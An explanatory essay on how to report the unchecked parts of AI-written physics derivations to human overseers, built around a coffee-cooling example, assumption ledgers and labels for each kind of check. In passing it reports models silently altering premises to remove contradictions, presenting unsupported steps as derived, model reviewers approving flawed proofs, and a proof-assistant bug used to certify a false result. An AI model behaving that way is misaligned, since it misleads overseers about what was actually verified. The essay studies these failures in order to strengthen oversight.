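# Reporting the unverified part of a derivation to human overseers

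## What a checked derivation leaves unchecked

A derivation in physics is a chain of steps from premises to a result. A premise is a statement about the world, or about a model of it, that the derivation uses without deriving, such as that a gas is dilute or that friction is negligible. Physicists have long checked derivations by hand. Language models now write them in minutes, and Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) point out in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* that an expert may need days to scrutinise an argument produced that fast. Software can check part of a derivation, but the overseer, who must decide whether to accept the result, needs to know which part. The unverified residue is everything the result depends on that no check has covered.

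### The software and its passes

Computer algebra systems such as Mathematica, Maple and SymPy manipulate formulas symbolically. *Discovering Symmetries of ODEs by Symbolic Regression* (2025) lists simplification, equation solving, differentiation and integration among their tasks, and contrasts these systems with numerical software, which works mainly with values. Computer algebra systems can also check a solution obtained elsewhere. For differential equations, Wolfram's *How to Check the Results of DSolve* recommends substituting the solution into the equation, simplifying, and seeing whether the result is True. If simplification is inconclusive, the user can try several sets of random numbers instead, though Wolfram concedes that numerical checks cannot verify a solution with certainty.

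A pass means that one named check succeeded on one exact statement. For example, a pass from the substitution check establishes that a particular formula satisfies a particular equation, but the check does not cover how the equation was obtained.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a language in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs, which a small fixed program called the kernel then checks. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) describes the kernel as a few thousand lines of code that experts audit once and then trust. When the kernel accepts a proof, the stated conclusion follows from the stated definitions and hypotheses, together with any axioms, which are named statements that the software accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means.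 For physics, Krippendorf and colleagues add the question of whether the assumptions suit the system under study. The proof assistant settles only whether the proof is valid. Deciding what the theorem means and whether the assumptions are suitable still requires scientific judgment and, often, measurement.

### A cup of coffee

Coffee at 90 °C stands in a room at 20 °C. When will it have cooled to 60 °C? The usual model has the coffee lose heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room:

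C dT/dt = −G(T − 20)

Here T is the coffee's temperature at time t, C is its heat capacity (the energy that warms it by one degree), and G is the rate of heat loss per degree of difference. Write u = T − 20 for the excess over the room. Then du/dt = −(G/C)u, so the excess decays exponentially, and since it starts at 70 degrees,

T(t) = 20 + 70 e^(−Gt/C)

The coffee reaches 60 °C when 70 e^(−Gt/C) = 40, that is, when e^(Gt/C) = 7/4. Taking logarithms gives

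t = (C/G) ln(7/4) ≈ 0.56 C/G

To check the solution by substitution, differentiate T(t) and multiply by C. The result, −G · 70 e^(−Gt/C), equals the right-hand side, −G(T − 20). At t = 0 the formula gives 90. At t = (C/G) ln(7/4) the exponential equals 4/7, so T = 20 + 40 = 60. The check doesn't use values for C or G, so it passes for every positive pair, whether they describe an espresso cup or a bathtub.

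In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) gave this question to two AI agents, one running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other GPT-6.1 Sol. Each had to choose a reasonable cup, support its answer with a Lean proof and get a human scientist to approve the assumptions. Without seeing each other's work, both agents arrived at the formula above, and both proofs passed.

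| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 250 mL cylinder, radius 4 cm | Cylindrical mug, with bounds on its material properties |
| What stores heat | Coffee only | Coffee and mug |
| Heat loss | One coefficient, 25 W per m² per degree | Separate losses from side and top |
| Room | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Time to reach 60 °C | About 22 minutes | 30 to 32 minutes |

Neither answer is a mistake, since the agents were describing different cups, but the table oversimplifies the numbers. For the Claude agent's cup, Lean certified only that the time lies between 1,100 and 2,100 seconds, or roughly 18 to 35 minutes. The 22-minute figure came from an ordinary floating-point evaluation outside the proof. The GPT agent's bound of 30 to 32 minutes holds for nominal parameter values. Over the full ranges the agent stated, the time runs from 18 to 59 minutes. An overseer who read "22 minutes,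 verified in Lean" would misunderstand what Lean had verified and would not learn that a different mug adds ten minutes.

### Six kinds of residue

A checked derivation leaves six kinds of things unchecked: physical premises, the translation of physics into symbols, side conditions, skipped steps, the reliability of the tool, and choices nobody wrote down. These categories can overlap, but each calls for a somewhat different question from the overseer.

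The main physical premise of the coffee derivation is that G stays constant, which is not true of an open cup. In *Teaching Transport Phenomena Around a Cup of Coffee* (2007), the chemical engineer Condoret modelled the cooling of three porcelain cups of hot water, and the model agreed well with measurements. In the model, one cup loses heat at 22.7 watts when the water is at 79 °C, including 12.0 watts by evaporation. At about 55 °C it loses 8.2 watts, including 2.8 by evaporation. Dividing each total by the water's excess over that day's room temperature of 21.8 °C gives a G of about 0.40 watts per degree at the start and 0.25 at the end, a fall of more than a third. Algebra alone would not have revealed this fall; it took measurements with a thermometer, a stopwatch and a balance. With a lid that stops evaporation, the simple exponential is again a fair approximation.

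Translation is the step from a physical idea to a formal symbol. C stands for the heat capacity of the coffee in the Claude agent's model and of the coffee and mug together in the GPT agent's, and the theorem about C is true under either definition. Douglas found a subtler case while writing out a well-known argument from quantum field theory in Lean. Textbooks describe a certain symmetry as acting on the theory's space of lowest-energy states. In the simplest version of the theory, it takes four applications of the symmetry to restore the underlying field φ, but only two to restore the coordinate on that space, which behaves like φ². The textbook description conflates the field with the coordinate, and Douglas noticed the slip only by trying to verify the formal version.

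A side condition is a requirement that must hold for a symbolic step to be valid. The guide to SymPy, a computer algebra system for the programming language Python, gives the standard example. SymPy simplifies √(x²) to x only if the user declares x to be positive, so anyone who relies on the simplified formula also relies on that declaration. Wolfram's *Manipulating Equations and Inequalities* explains that Mathematica's Solve command returns only generic solutions. For ax + b = 0, it omits the case in which a and b are both zero and every x is a solution, while the Reduce command includes it. In the coffee problem, the side condition is that C and G are positive. If G = 0, as in a perfect thermos, the coffee never reaches 60 °C and the formula divides by zero. If G is negative, the substitution check still passes, but the formula gives a negative time. Research papers can also miss special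 cases. Krippendorf and colleagues cite a stability condition from 2006, for a model with two Higgs fields instead of one, that was widely used but turned out to miss edge cases.

Skipped steps are harder to notice, because the formulas on either side of the gap may both be right. Substitution shows that T(t) is *a* solution of the cooling equation. To conclude that the coffee follows it, one must also know that no other solution starts at 90 °C. A standard theorem guarantees this, but substitution does not test it. In harder problems, the missing piece may be most of the argument. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to derive published results for *PHYRD*, a benchmark of research-level derivations, and marked each part of each answer. Of the 31 parts that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong, 20 were incomplete or unsupported, and some of these stated the result without the independent derivation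 the problem required. Checking only the final formula would pass such an answer whenever the formula was correct.

The tool used to check a derivation can also be faulty. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes a routine in a computer algebra library that failed on the library's own documented examples. The project found the fault because it first tried every new tool on a problem with a known answer. Proof assistants have a much smaller core to trust, but that core is still software. The release note in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, including false ones. Three days earlier, someone had used the bug to publish an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences of whole numbers. According to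 the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the fix went out an hour after the report. The risk is tiny for a problem like the cup of coffee, but Lean's manual puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in its "malicious" category, for which it advises the strictest checks.

The last kind, choices nobody wrote down, is hard to catch because there is no line for an overseer to question. Medvedev and colleagues give the example of a box of 50 black and white balls from which someone has drawn ten, all black. The problem is to find the probability that the next ball is black, given the average share of black balls in such boxes and the spread of that share. A short derivation in ordinary language can convince a reader without stating which family of probability distributions it assumes or whether the drawn balls go back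 into the box. The family has to be assumed because an average and a spread do not determine a distribution. Both agents chose the same family and answered 313/384, so their agreement is not evidence that the family was right.

The coffee example also involves a choice of this sort. The published summary of the Claude agent's assumptions gives the cup's volume, radius and heat-loss coefficient, but not which surfaces lose heat. A 250 mL cylinder with a radius of 4 cm is about 5 cm tall, with 125 cm² of side and 50 cm² each of top and base. If the side and top lose heat, G is about 0.44 watts per degree. Treating the coffee as water gives a heat capacity of about 1,050 joules per degree and a cooling time of 22 minutes. If the base loses heat at the same rate, G rises to 0.56 and the time drops to 17 minutes, which is below the range that Lean certified, so the agent evidently left the base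 out. That may well be reasonable, and Condoret did the same on the ground that the table blocks the heat, but a reader of the summary can discover the choice only by redoing the calculation.

### Which errors get past the checks

How much this matters for oversight depends on where AI systems go wrong. Douglas holds that their characteristic error is to invent an assumption, adopt an unphysical premise or drop a subtlety, and then present that step as derived. Douglas considers wrong algebra less worrying because software catches it. This is an expert's judgment, given without error counts.

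The counts that exist support a narrower version of it. In another part of their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues changed a condition in a published theory and asked five models to work out the consequences, once unaided and once with tools for symbolic computation and literature search. Comparing 209 pairs of answers, they sorted the wrong parts by main error:

| Main error | Without tools | With tools |
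|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 123 | 67 |
| Conceptual | 70 | 75 |
| Incomplete or unsupported | 74 | 50 |
| Derivation | 28 | 16 |

Without tools, the models' most common error was plain miscalculation, which is not what Douglas describes. With tools, calculation errors fell by almost half but conceptual errors did not fall, so conceptual errors became the largest group. The two runs also differed in how much reasoning the models could do, so the tools may not account for the whole drop. And "conceptual" is a broader label than "invented assumption". Still, an overseer mostly sees derivations that have already been through software, so the tool-assisted results are the relevant ones.

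*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in quantum field theory, weaker models make mostly conceptual errors, which are uncommon among stronger models. The stronger models usually apply the right physics, and when they fail they miscalculate, give a familiar textbook result instead of the one required, or answer for a different quantity. Better models may therefore invent fewer premises than Douglas fears. But a textbook result for another problem, or a correct formula for the wrong quantity, can still satisfy its own equation and so pass a substitution check.

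## Writing the assumption ledger

An assumption ledger records every premise, step and check in a derivation, along with what each entry depends on. Each entry has its own line and name, so a reader can point to it and dispute it. A derivation in ordinary prose leaves out some premises and runs others together, and an overseer can object only to statements that are written down. The first step is therefore to break the derivation into separate statements.

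### One statement per entry

The sentence "the coffee loses heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room" makes at least three claims: the coffee has a single temperature, the room stays at a fixed temperature, and the constant of proportionality does not change as the coffee cools. A statement needs to be split if somebody could reject part of it and keep the rest. Evaporation from an open cup undermines the claim about the constant but not the other two, so each claim needs its own entry. *AutoAssumption* (2026) separates assumptions for a different purpose. It writes machine-learning algorithms as graphs of assumptions, definitions and theorems, then uses a language model to change one assumption at a time and derive a variant, which would not work if a node held two assumptions.

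An entry needs six fields: type, exact statement, reason, dependencies, author and history. The type distinguishes an assumption from a step or a computation. The statement must be exact enough to use in a calculation, for example "no heat leaves through the base" rather than "little heat leaves through the base". The dependencies are the earlier entries that this one uses, so that readers can trace a result back to its premises. The author field shows whether the questioner specified something or a model chose it, and the history keeps earlier versions and the reasons for changing them.

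An overseer can use the reason for an assumption to judge whether it suits the case at hand. An article on heat flow in Chem 13 News (2019) assumes that a covered coffee cup loses heat through its base at the same rate as through its walls and cover. According to the article, this is certainly not the case, but the base is small and so the error is too. That reason fails for the Claude agent's cup, because including the base shortens the cooling time by five minutes. Because the article gives its reason, a reader can see that the assumption does not suit a wide, shallow cup.

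### Before deriving, and again during it

Premises should go into the ledger before the derivation starts, since a model may change them partway through without saying so. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this modeling drift in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*. In their example, a ball slides along a horizontal rail from A to B and then down an arc into an electric field. The model writes that A and B differ in height, which contradicts "horizontal", and gets a negative value for the square of a speed. It then sets the electric field to zero instead of correcting the height, and the contradiction disappears. If the ledger had already contained the entry "A and B are at the same height", a checker could have compared the faulty equation with it.

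Other evidence also suggests that models do not do this unprompted. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) reports that models that can recognise a faulty premise often miss it when answering a question that contains it. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 pieces of code written by language models and found at least two unwritten assumptions behind each, with an average of 3.8. Its remedy is to have the model write out its assumptions in the same step as the code.

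Yang and colleagues trained models to write their premises in a separate block before solving each problem, and scores on one physics benchmark rose by up to 12.2 points. But the training also rewarded physically consistent working and correct answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the separate block.

A list of assumptions made at the start will be incomplete, because some premises become apparent only when a step requires them. In the experiments of Medvedev and colleagues, the agent could add assumptions as its Lean proof required them, and a human scientist then reviewed them. The GPT agent's coffee model went through four rounds of human review, and the Claude agent's went through one.

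### A working ledger for theoretical physics

Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026), in *Solver Agent*, built a system around such a ledger and used the system to prove a theorem in F-theory, a branch of string theory. A language model called the main solver breaks a problem into parts and hands computations to sub-agents, which are other language models with their own software. Separate models act as verifiers. They all write to one ledger. Each entry has a type, a status, a summary, a detailed body and a list of the earlier entries it relies on.

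There are eleven types of entry. The main solver writes assumptions, derivations and results. An assumption entry can hold a definition, a convention, a reading of the question or the range over which a result should be valid. A result entry interprets a computation and must cite it. The sub-agents write entries for symbolic computations, numerical computations, literature lookups and analyses of Calabi–Yau spaces, the geometries on which the theory is built. Each computation entry records the task, code and output. The remaining types hold verifiers' verdicts, corrections, the proposed final answer and any later instructions from the researcher.

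The ledger is append-only. When a verifier rejects a step, the step stays in the record with a changed status and the verdict beside it, and the main solver appends a replacement with its own dependencies. In Morgensztern and colleagues' schematic example, the final answer depends on every entry except the rejected one. Keeping rejected steps is useful to an overseer, who may want to check more closely a premise that first appeared just after a rejection. Because each entry lists its dependencies, the ledger also forms a directed graph, and the researcher can trace a conclusion back to the assumptions it rests on.

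Before deriving anything, the main solver must record how it interprets the question. If there is more than one reasonable interpretation, it must enter its choice as an assumption. For example, "When will the coffee cool?" could refer to an open mug or a paper cup with a lid. An entry reading "open mug" would let a questioner who meant the paper cup see at once that the system was solving the wrong problem. Every step that used the assumption would cite the entry.

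A step verifier sees one ledger entry and the entries it cites, restates the claim and tries to derive it independently. A second verifier reads the whole ledger, working back from the answer to look for missing steps and for assumptions that were overlooked or strengthened without notice. The system withholds the answer until the second verifier accepts it. But the main solver selects which steps are pivotal enough for individual review, so only the second verifier can catch a hidden premise in a step the solver did not select.

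Morgensztern and colleagues acknowledge that the ledger is not a formal proof, that its entries have no formal logical meaning, and that a verifier's approval is not a machine-checked certificate, so a tidy record can document a flawed argument. They add that "an assumption can only be scrutinized once it has been written down", and that the system may fail to notice that it made a choice. In their own use, they found the system better than ordinary chat interfaces at spotting inconsistencies in a question and at not declaring results it did not have.

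### Accounting for every change

A stricter format can force some unwritten premises into view. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, rewrite an answer as a sequence of states, each a short list of what the argument has established so far and what it still has to find. Every step from one state to the next carries one of three justifications: a citation, a computation, or a fact given in the problem. The rule for accepting a step is

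Δ(before, after) ⊆ L(justification)

where Δ is the set of changes between the two states and L is the set of changes that the justification permits. Any premise that the justification needs must already be in the earlier state. A separate check compares the very first state with the wording of the problem, since a convenient premise could otherwise slip in there.

Suppose the earlier state for the coffee contains du/dt = −(G/C)u and u = 70 at t = 0, and the next adds u = 70 e^(−Gt/C) by computation. That step is valid only if G and C are constant. If the earlier state does not include this, a careful judge should reject the step, and whoever repairs the argument must first add a separate step stating that G is constant. The format has no suitable justification for that added step, because the question does not say that G is constant and no computation can show it. The nearest fit is a citation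 of the usual law of cooling, which would make a modelling choice look like an established fact. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that experimental science would need further types of justification, including one for model assumptions, and a physics ledger needs that type from the start.

They split the chance of missing an error into two parts:

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it, given that it is exposed)

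The format is meant to reduce the first term. The proof shows that a hidden premise must either appear as a change that nothing permits or leave the record incomplete, and that a correct verifier would reject the step in both cases. This is weaker than it sounds, because when the premise appears nowhere in the record, the judge still has to notice that the step does not follow without it. Judges have the same problem with prose, but here it is confined to one step.

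So the test matters more than the proof. Saldivar and Slivinski generated 95 proofs by machine across 15 fields and planted one error in each. The same model, GPT-5.5 with web search, judged each proof both step by step in the new format and as a whole.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught reading the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
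| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| All | 95 | 90 | 79 |

Nearly all of the advantage is in hidden premises, as the theory predicts, and the format is the likely cause because the model was the same in both conditions. But errors planted by a machine may be easier to find than those a solver makes by accident. On 185 real expert-level questions, the step-by-step system accepted 105 answers, only five of them in physics, and 96 of the 105 matched the answer key. Two models that only rated their confidence in each answer had 97 and 98 matches among the 105 answers each rated highest. The methods made different mistakes, which is a reason to use both, but the new format did not make the accepted answers more accurate overall.

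Some errors leave no visible change. Saldivar and Slivinski give the examples of misreading "at most" as "at least" in the first state and using a term whose meaning shifts gradually over several steps. In the coffee problem, C could stand for the coffee in one line and for the coffee and mug in the next.

### A reason for each assumption

*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) describes a permanent shared record for groups of AI agents doing scientific research. An agent that relies on a claim without evidence must enter it as an assumption and give a rationale, which should explain what the claim does in the argument and why it is plausible. Software can confirm that the rationale field is filled in, but not that the rationale is any good. In Pratt's view, the required field prompts the agent to write something that a reader can judge, even if it amounts to "because I say so".

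In Pratt's worked example, an agent argues for using a particular lung cancer cell line in a pilot experiment, assuming that the line follows a pattern reported in four similar lines. In its rationale, the agent states that the laboratory's records contain no exception to the pattern, that nobody has searched the literature systematically, and that a direct measurement could overturn the assumption. This tells an overseer far more than "assumed typical" would. The example is synthetic, and Pratt leaves testing with real research groups to future work, so there is no evidence yet that requiring rationales leads agents to make better assumptions or admit more of them.

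### Finding what nobody wrote

All three systems can examine an assumption only after a person or model has noticed it. Asking the model that wrote a derivation to list what it left out is worth doing but not enough. *Grading the Unspoken* (2026) tested models on twelve questions in quantum field theory and string theory, and found that they handled explicit derivations almost perfectly but systematically failed to reconstruct tacit reasoning. Twelve questions is a small sample, but the result is a reason to approach the derivation from outside as well.

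One way to find assumptions is to have a second solver derive the result independently and then compare the two ledgers. In the coffee problem, this brings up the mug's stored heat, which one agent counted and the other did not. But comparison reveals only the assumptions on which the solvers differ. Both coffee agents assumed that the rate of heat loss per degree was constant, which Condoret's measurements contradict for an open cup. Medvedev and colleagues also asked both agents when to add salt to heating water so that it boils sooner. One agent assumed 10 grams of salt per litre and the other a range of about 20 to 50, so a comparison would show that the quantity was an assumption. It would miss the assumption, made by both agents, that the heater's output was constant.

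Limiting cases, which test whether a formula still behaves sensibly when one quantity is extreme, can expose assumptions that both solvers share. In the GPT agent's model, the mug adds to the heat capacity C, so a heavier mug makes the coffee cool more slowly. In practice, a thick, cold mug cools coffee quickly. The model misses this because it assumes the mug starts at 90 °C along with the coffee.

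The blogger dynomight, in *LLMs predict my coffee*, asked language models about 227 grams of boiling water poured into a 570-gram ceramic mug at room temperature, 20 °C. If the ceramic stores about 0.9 joules per gram per degree, warming the mug would by itself cool the water to roughly 72 °C. "The mug stores heat" can therefore mean a longer or shorter wait, depending on the mug's starting temperature, which is easy to leave out.

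It also helps to ask what would make each step false. Symposium has a field for this, the criterion, where an agent citing evidence can state what result would have contradicted the claim. The cooling equation could fail, for example, if a metal table drew heat through the base, a draught started halfway through, or someone drank the coffee, and each of these possibilities points to a premise.

The wording of the original request also matters. Morgensztern and colleagues advise against asking a system to prove a stated theorem, because the system may produce a flawed proof of something false. They instead asked under what conditions the conclusion would hold, and compared the reply with the conditions they had in mind. In the coffee example, "under what conditions does the temperature fall exponentially?" is a better request than "show that the temperature falls exponentially".

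### Where to stop

These methods could produce entries indefinitely, and a ledger that included them all would hide the few that matter. Pratt notes that any claim may rest on "an enormous number of assumptions", down to assumptions about the nature of reality. Dynomight's list for a cooling mug includes surface tension and the water reabsorbing air as it cools, and *LLMs predict my coffee* leaves open details such as the humidity and what the table is made of.

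Pratt's rule is to state an assumption when the argument needs it and some readers might contest it, so which assumptions need stating changes as a field settles its disputes. A second test, for calculations, is whether a reasonable alternative assumption would change the answer by more than the overseer can tolerate. By that test, the base of the cup needs an entry because it changes the answer by five minutes, but reabsorbed air presumably doesn't need one. Somebody has to estimate an effect to apply this test, and people sometimes misjudge small effects. A single entry that lists the neglected effects, with a rough reason for neglecting them, at least shows the overseer which ones somebody considered.

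In the eight runs by Medvedev and colleagues, Lean checked proofs of up to 428 lines, while the human reviewer read between 16 and 97 lines of assumptions and conclusions, typically about 30. Reviewers may not read a much longer ledger carefully.

### The coffee ledger

The table shows the coffee derivation for the Claude agent's cup. The two temperatures, 90 °C and 60 °C, come from the question. A stands for an assumption, D for a derivation step and N for a numerical computation, and the last column combines author and history.

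| Entry | Exact statement | Reason | Depends on | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The room stays at 20 °C. | A common indoor temperature; not a measurement. | None | Agent's summary |
| A2 | At any moment the coffee has one temperature, T, throughout. | Currents in the hot liquid keep it mixed. | None | Added on review |
| A3 | The coffee fills a cylinder of radius 4 cm to a volume of 250 mL. | A choice; the question leaves the cup open. | None | Agent's summary |
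| A4 | Coffee stores heat as water does, about 4.2 J per gram per degree. | Coffee is nearly all water. | None | Added on review |
| A5 | The mug stores no heat. | A simplification. The GPT agent counted its mug and got 30 to 32 minutes. | None | Agent's summary |
| A6 | No heat leaves through the base. | The table blocks it. If the base lost heat like the side, the time would be 17 minutes. | None | Added on review |
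| A7 | The side and top lose 25 W per m² for each degree above the room, at every coffee temperature. | One figure for all losses, including evaporation. Condoret's measurements on open cups contradict a constant figure. | None | Agent's summary |
| D1 | C dT/dt = −G(T − 20), where C and G are positive constants. | The heat the coffee loses equals the heat leaving through the side and top. | A1, A2, A4–A7 | Worked derivation |
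| D2 | T(t) = 20 + 70 e^(−Gt/C) satisfies D1 and equals 90 at t = 0. | Substitution. | Question, D1 | Worked derivation |
| D3 | No other solution of D1 equals 90 at t = 0. | A standard uniqueness theorem. | Question, D1 | Added on review |
| D4 | The coffee reaches 60 °C at t = (C/G) ln(7/4). | Algebra. | Question, D2, D3 | Worked derivation |
| N1 | With C = 1,050 J and G = 0.44 W per degree, t is about 22 minutes. | Arithmetic from the volume, the areas and D4. | A3–A7, D4 | Worked derivation |

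The published summary of the agent's assumptions covers four of the seven A entries. The other three come from redoing the calculation. A7 stays in the ledger despite the measurements against it, because the 22-minute figure depends on it and an overseer needs to see both the assumption and the objection.

The effect of rejecting A5 depends on the mug's starting temperature. If the mug starts at 90 °C and stays as hot as the coffee, D1 keeps its form and only the value of C changes. If the mug starts cold, its temperature needs its own equation, so D1 no longer holds and D2 to N1 all have to be redone.

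## Labelling each step with what was checked

The coffee ledger shows what each entry depends on, but not whether or how anyone has checked it. Status labels add this information. Each label records one check and its outcome, so an entry that has had three checks has three labels.

### Why "verified" and "unverified" are too few

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes three things that the word "verified" conflates: the claim a researcher makes, the artefact a tool runs (such as a formal theorem or a script), and the tool's verdict on that artefact. If a script tests an identity only at a = 2 and b = 3, its verdict may be correct, but it covers only that case. Eigner and colleagues therefore reserve "proved" for a general proof or an exact certificate, and use "checked on examples" and "numerically supported" for weaker evidence. When they ran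 their tools on a small example, the tools proved one of two readings of an ambiguous claim and refuted the other, so neither "verified" nor "unverified" would have described the claim.

"Unverified" is just as vague. It could mean that nobody looked, that a program ran out of time, or that somebody found a counterexample. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, describe a system that confused such cases while searching for proofs of an open problem in coding theory. Three language models reviewed each proof and had to approve it unanimously. Twelve attempts reached the reviewers. In ten of them, one reviewer returned an error or an unreadable response, which the software stored as a rejection. Those ten attempts could not have been approved even if the proofs were correct, and the record looked the same as if all three models had read the proof and rejected it.

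Even results from a proof assistant need several labels. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) distinguishes six states, including "compiled", which means only that the software could process the file. The file may still contain placeholders for missing proofs, such as Lean's "sorry".

### Nine labels

| Label | When it applies | What can still be wrong |
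|---|---|---|
| Proved by a kernel | The kernel of a proof assistant accepted a complete proof of this exact formal statement, with no placeholders. | The formal statement may not match the physical claim, or its hypotheses may be false of the real system. |
| Passed symbolically | A computer algebra system confirmed this exact formula under recorded conditions. | A condition may not hold in the case at hand, or the software may have a bug. |
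| Agreed numerically | Two expressions matched within a stated tolerance at listed points. | They may differ at other points, or by less than the tolerance. |
| Reviewed by another model | A named model read stated material and reported no error. | The reviewer may have missed the error or share the mistaken assumption behind it. |
| Taken from a cited source | The statement appears in a named source, and someone has compared its conditions with this case. | The source may be wrong, or the comparison careless. |
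| Accepted by a named person | That person read this exact statement and accepted it for this use. | The person may have misjudged it. |
| Unchecked | No check has run. | Anything. |
| Inconclusive | A check ran and neither confirmed nor refuted the statement. | The statement may be true or false. |
| Failed | A check produced a counterexample or another demonstrable error. | The check may have tested a mistranslation, and a small repair may save the statement. |

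Every entry starts as unchecked, as new theorems do in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a system for translating mathematics into formal statements. If the checker crashes before reading an entry, the entry should stay unchecked, with a note of the crash. *MECA* (2026), which describes an agent that constructs mathematical conjectures, also records engineering failures separately from mathematical outcomes.

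Numerical agreement at sampled points doesn't prove that two expressions are equal. For example, x and x + sin(πx) agree at every whole number and differ everywhere else, so a script that samples only whole numbers would pass them as equal. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) separates ordinary floating-point evidence from a rigorous certificate, such as interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding error and can cover a whole range of values. When a step was checked numerically, the ledger should record which kind of evidence supports it.

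Checking a citation takes more than finding the theorem. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instructs its model reviewers to check that all the hypotheses of a cited theorem hold and that its conclusion is strong enough. Entry D3 of the coffee ledger cites a theorem to show that the cooling equation has only one solution starting at 90 °C. One version of the theorem requires the rate of change to vary no faster than some fixed multiple of the temperature, and the cooling equation meets this requirement because its right-hand side is a straight line in T. An equation that does not meet the requirement can have more than one solution. For example, du/dt = √u, starting from zero, has the solutions u = 0 and u = t²/4.

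Model review needs its own label because models approve things they should not. In three of the twelve cases in Xu and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro approved a proof that GPT-5.4 rejected, and each proof was presented as settling the open problem. No expert ruled on the three disputes, but a system with Gemini as its only reviewer would have announced a solution three times. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, never counts a claim as proven on a model's decision alone. The ledger should name the reviewing model, list what it read and record any disagreement.

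An entry can carry conflicting labels. The human scientist who reviewed the Claude agent's coffee assumptions accepted A7, the constant rate of heat loss, but Condoret's measurements refute it as an exact statement about open cups. The ledger should show both. An overseer may need only an approximation, such as "25 W per m² per degree is a fair average between 90 °C and 60 °C". That is a different statement, so it needs its own entry, and nobody has checked it yet.

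### Failure to prove and refutation

The line between "inconclusive" and "failed" has an exact form in Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, a system that assembles specialised AI agents for scientific problems. It uses two verifiers. V looks for evidence that a result is correct, W looks for evidence that it is incorrect, and the decision has three values:

- pass, if V accepts some certificate for the result
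- fail, if W accepts some certificate against it
- inconclusive, otherwise

Both verifiers must be sound, meaning that V never accepts a certificate for an incorrect result and W never accepts one against a correct result. Neither has to be complete, so a correct result may have no certificate that V can accept. A rule that treated "inconclusive" as "fail" would reject that result, and Wong and colleagues use this case to prove that the two-valued rule is unsound in general. If V and W both accept, one of them must be faulty, and the system stops.

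Computer algebra provides everyday examples. Let a be the coffee's starting excess over the room and b its final excess. One solver writes the cooling time as (C/G) ln(a/b), another as (C/G)(ln a − ln b). To compare the logarithms, the software subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero:

ln(a/b) − ln a + ln b

For hot coffee, a and b are positive and the difference is zero. Unless a and b are declared positive, though, the software has to allow for other values. At a = 1 and b = −1, for example, the difference is 2πi under the usual definition of the complex logarithm. A careful system therefore leaves the expression unsimplified, and a script that checks for zero doesn't find it, even though the two solvers' answers match for hot coffee.

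Sometimes the software merely lacks the right rule. The number √(3 + 2√2) equals 1 + √2, as squaring the second expression shows, but a simplifier with no method for nested roots will not reduce their difference to zero. *Automated Symbolic and Numerical Testing of DLMF Formulae using Computer Algebra Systems* (2021) describes tests of formulas from a standard reference library, in which the program Maple simplified the difference or ratio of a formula's two sides. Simplification was much more successful when the expressions were first converted into other forms, which the project found by trial and error. Whether a formula passed could thus depend on a choice unrelated to whether it was true. Better software cannot remove the problem entirely, because Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide, for every expression built from functions such as sines, exponentials and absolute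 values, whether it is zero everywhere.

Scripts can introduce their own mistakes. According to SymPy's *Logic Module*, the test == compares the structure of two expressions, so (x + 1)² == x² + 2x + 1 returns False even though the two are equal for every x. When SymPy cannot determine whether a symbol is positive, it returns None, which SymPy's *Symbolic and fuzzy booleans* explains as "maybe" or "unknown". Python treats None as false in an ordinary if-statement, so a script that doesn't handle None separately will treat "unknown" as "no".

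The label "failed" requires a counterexample, which is a set of values that meet all the step's conditions but make its two sides differ by more than rounding error could explain. An objection from a reviewing model is not enough. *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking the claims of financial agents, treats a failure reported by a learned model as an abstention, and rejects a claim only when a deterministic check proves a violation. In a physics ledger, a step that a model objects to should be marked inconclusive until someone confirms the objection.

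### What a symbolic pass must record

A symbolic pass means little without its conditions, so the record needs the exact expressions before and after the step, the declared domain of every symbol, the side conditions, and the software's name, version and command. Eigner and colleagues accept only tools that keep versions, so that someone can repeat a run, and that give access to the complete output, including warnings.

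Replacing √(x²) with x, where x is how many degrees warmer the coffee is than the room, is correct only when x ≥ 0. In a 20 °C room, coffee at 90 °C gives x = 70, and the square root of 4,900 is 70, so the step is right. Iced coffee at 5 °C gives x = −15, but the square root of 225 is 15, so the step changes the sign. Unless the derivation declares that x ≥ 0, the correct replacement is the absolute value |x|. An overseer who sees "x ≥ 0" in the record knows that the result does not carry over to drinks colder than the room.

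A cancelled factor is harder to spot. A common way to solve the cooling equation, du/dt = −(G/C)u, is to divide both sides by u:

(1/u) du/dt = −G/C

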